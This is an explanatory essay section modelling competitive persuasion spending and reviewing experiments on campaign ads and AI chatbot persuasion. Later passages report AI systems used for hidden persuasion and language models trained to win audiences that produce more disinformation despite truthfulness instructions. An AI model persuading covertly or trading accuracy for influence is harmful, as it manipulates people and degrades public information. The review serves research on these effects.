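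They found that competition changed the effects of frames without eliminating them, and that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. The share rule counts only spending, but it can allow for a simple difference in quality. If one unit of Red's advertising works as well as two of Blue's, Red's budget should count double. This adjustment fails if people stop responding to a message after hearing it once, because further spending then has no effect.

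In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman also studied messages that arrive at different times. When days or weeks separated the two sides' messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one. A minority, who had thought more carefully about the first message, gave that one more weight.

The majority's response agrees with the share rule, which favors the late spender when only the final opinion counts. But under the rule, only later spending weakens early messages, while Chong and Druckman found that these messages also faded on their own.

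### How long persuasion lasts

Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, measured this fading during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. The incumbent's campaign let them control about $2 million of television and radio advertising. They randomized the start date and amount of advertising in each media market, then tracked opinion by telephone. *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the randomized-trial research center J-PAL, describes the effects on voting preferences as strong but short-lived. Gerber and colleagues found no remaining effect in the week after people saw the ads.

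DeGroot averaging does not explain why the effect fades. If advertising raises everyone's support for a candidate by the same amount, every average rises by that amount too, so the increase lasts forever. The model that Christia and colleagues use also makes the increase permanent, because spending changes people's innate opinions. Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics would make it fade if advertising changed only expressed opinions, since these would then move back toward people's innate opinions.

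Conversations with AI systems have longer-lasting effects. In one test from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed social media with a chatbot that either favored it or gave a balanced view. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a set of experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. In a follow-up after one month, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

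*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. People in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. Among the 2,782 people who returned 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

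Fading reduces the advantage of spending early. In the earlier example of an evenly split voter who hears two campaigns, suppose Red spends its one unit in the first campaign and Blue spends its one unit in the second. If a fraction δ of Red's gain survives until the second campaign, Red's share is 0.75 after the first campaign and 0.25 + 0.125δ after the second. If both opinions count, Red's total is 1 + 0.125δ, so its advantage is proportional to δ.

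| Message | Time since message | Fraction of effect left (δ) | Early spender's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio ads (Gerber and colleagues) | Within a week | About 0 | 1.00 |
| AI conversation about social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| AI conversation about policy (*The Levers of Political Persuasion*) | 1 month | 0.36–0.42 | 1.05 |
| AI conversation about policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5–10 months | 0.14 | 1.02 |

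When δ is 0, opinions return to their starting point before each campaign. The contest is then the offline game that Bastopcu and colleagues study, with the same voters counted as a new audience each time. That game fits television campaigns weeks apart better than Etesami's model, in which opinions last. For conversations a month apart, a realistic model would lie between the two. The two-phase model by Dhamal and colleagues is also between them, because people carry over only part of their earlier opinion.

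If only the final opinion counts, fading makes late spending even more attractive. It also weakens the reason to invest early in someone like Ben, whose influence takes time to spread.

### Whether campaigns move opinion at all

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate is zero. The average effect was zero both in 40 field experiments and in nine more that they ran themselves, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold. Mother Jones reports that contact a few months before an election looked promising at first, but its effect had worn off by Election Day.

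Evidence on advertising is similar. Climate Advocacy Lab summarizes 59 experiments in which 34,000 people saw real ads from the 2016 presidential race. The ads slightly changed how favorably people viewed the candidates but had no significant effect on vote choice.

*Does political campaigning make a difference to election results?*, a British commentary, contrasts Kalla and Broockman's result with studies that found an effect of local campaigning in Britain. Some of these studies compare parties' activity and spending across constituencies, which is weaker evidence than randomized experiments because parties may spend more where they already expect to do well.

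A result near zero is also compatible with the share rule if both parties have already spent heavily. If a voter starts evenly split and nobody has spent anything, 0.1 units from Red raise its share by 4.5 percentage points. If each party has already spent 10 units, the same 0.1 raises it by only 0.24 points. But party loyalty could produce the same result by making voters hard to move from the start. Experiments that add a little more contact cannot distinguish these explanations. Stopping Red's campaign altogether would, because Red would lose most of the voter's support if heavy spending on both sides explained the result, while a loyal voter would hardly change.

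Some voters are easier to persuade than others. According to Scholars Strategy Network (2017), the campaign group Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, targeting those voters won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting.

The share rule gives everyone's initial opinion a weight of one unit, but the equilibrium formula can be adapted to weights that differ. Influencer j still divides its total support in proportion to influence, but now subtracts h_i x_ij instead of x_ij, where h_i is the weight of individual i's initial opinion. Suppose two equally influential voters are each evenly split between two parties, their initial opinions have weights of 1 and 3, and each party has 2 units to spend. Each party should spend 1.5 units on the first voter and 0.5 on the second. Both parties therefore spend less on a person who is more resistant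 to advertising, even if that person's influence is unchanged.

### What AI persuaders add

Conversations with AI move opinions more than ordinary campaign contact does. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes how David Rand and colleagues tested such conversations with 2,306 citizens before the 2024 US presidential election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional ads in the previous two elections. The effect was about 10 points in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the same research, reports an effect of at least 10 points on opinions about a Massachusetts ballot measure.

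The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also provide evidence for diminishing returns, the assumption on which most of the equilibrium theorems rest. Their AI persuaders normally made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and were more persuasive than elite human debaters. An AI limited to human speed and message length made about 12 claims and moved people by roughly 9.7 points. Without those limits, the AI made about 25 more claims but moved people only 4.2 points further. Across human and AI persuaders, the effect rose approximately with the logarithm of the number of claims, which is consistent with diminishing returns. The limits changed more than the number of claims, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of each claim.

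Accuracy mattered little. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were largely unable to tell them apart.

These experiments pay people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a persuader has to wait for a chance to raise the subject. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some people received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

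Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a proposed monthly payment shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the topic, but only 60% did, even after they added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it.

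The fact that some people never encountered the topic explains only part of the difference. If the hidden persuasion had no effect on them, its average effect on the other 60% was 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

The main lesson for influence games is that if money buys little attention, budgets are small in the units the share rule uses, and influencers should spend nothing on many people.

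The games also assume that influencers want favorable opinions, but campaigns often want actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. An influencer that wants signatures could therefore choose the wrong strategy if it maximizes its share of opinion.

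### Two AI persuaders and one audience

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which two AI persuaders compete on equal terms over people's political attitudes. Several similar experiments give some support to the idea that opposing messages offset each other. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a Japanese experiment with 480 people in which one AI agent encouraged them to do something. In one version, a second agent argued against each of the first agent's statements, which suppressed the change in attitudes.

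In the first experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 people each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Their initial belief averaged 55 out of 100. An AI that argued for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and one that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1. People who had heard the case for the theory then had a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

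These figures allow a rough check of the share rule. Raising a share from 0.55 to 0.686 takes 0.43 units of spending, and lowering it from 0.55 to 0.429 takes 0.28. If the opposing message comes second, the rule predicts a final share of 0.686/1.28, or about 0.535, which is slightly below the starting share. The final share in the experiment was also below the start, but lower than predicted, at about 0.49. The second conversation may have had a larger effect because people were also told during it that the first AI had misled them.

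When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11. Nearly all the theories were false, so a rule requiring accuracy can favor one side even if both have the same amount of time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same AI model defend opposite answers to a question about science or technology. Both sides had equal space, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The proportion of human judges who chose the correct answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Judges did not improve when there was only one AI advocate, assigned either the correct or the incorrect answer.

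If equal space counts as equal spending, the share rule moves opinion toward an even split but never past it. A result above 50% would therefore mean that the correct side's messages were more effective. The evidence is weak because the five experiments averaged about 100 people each (507 in total), and 57.6% is not reliably above half in a group of that size.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that the order of arguments also affects language models acting as judges, giving the second debater an advantage when debaters take turns.

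### Training models to win an audience

In an influence game, a party chooses whom to spend money on but not what to say. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition over the message. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each candidate or product, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training made the model more likely to produce messages like the winning one.

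In the election task, the trained models beat their original versions in about 52% to 55% of comparisons. The proportion of messages with disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama, although the models had instructions to remain truthful. Llama's social media posts, however, contained less disinformation after training.

El and Zou trained models with two methods. When the resulting models competed with each other in the election task, neither won more than about 52% of comparisons. Most of the advantage over an untrained rival therefore disappears when both sides train, but the additional disinformation remains. A constant-sum payoff does not capture this harm, because it measures only how the influencers divide the audience.

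The audiences in training were simulated, but El and Zou also tested one of the sales models with people, who preferred the trained model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

### Predicted and actual spending

Nobody appears to have tested the equilibrium spending predicted by these network models against data from real campaigns or online platforms. The simple formula predicts that, among people on whom every influencer spends, one plus the total spending on a person is proportional to that person's influence weight. Testing this would require data on each influencer's spending per person, a way to convert money into the model's units, and influence weights estimated separately from the spending. The test would also have to account for differences in how easily people change their minds, since these can alter the best allocation even when the network stays the same.
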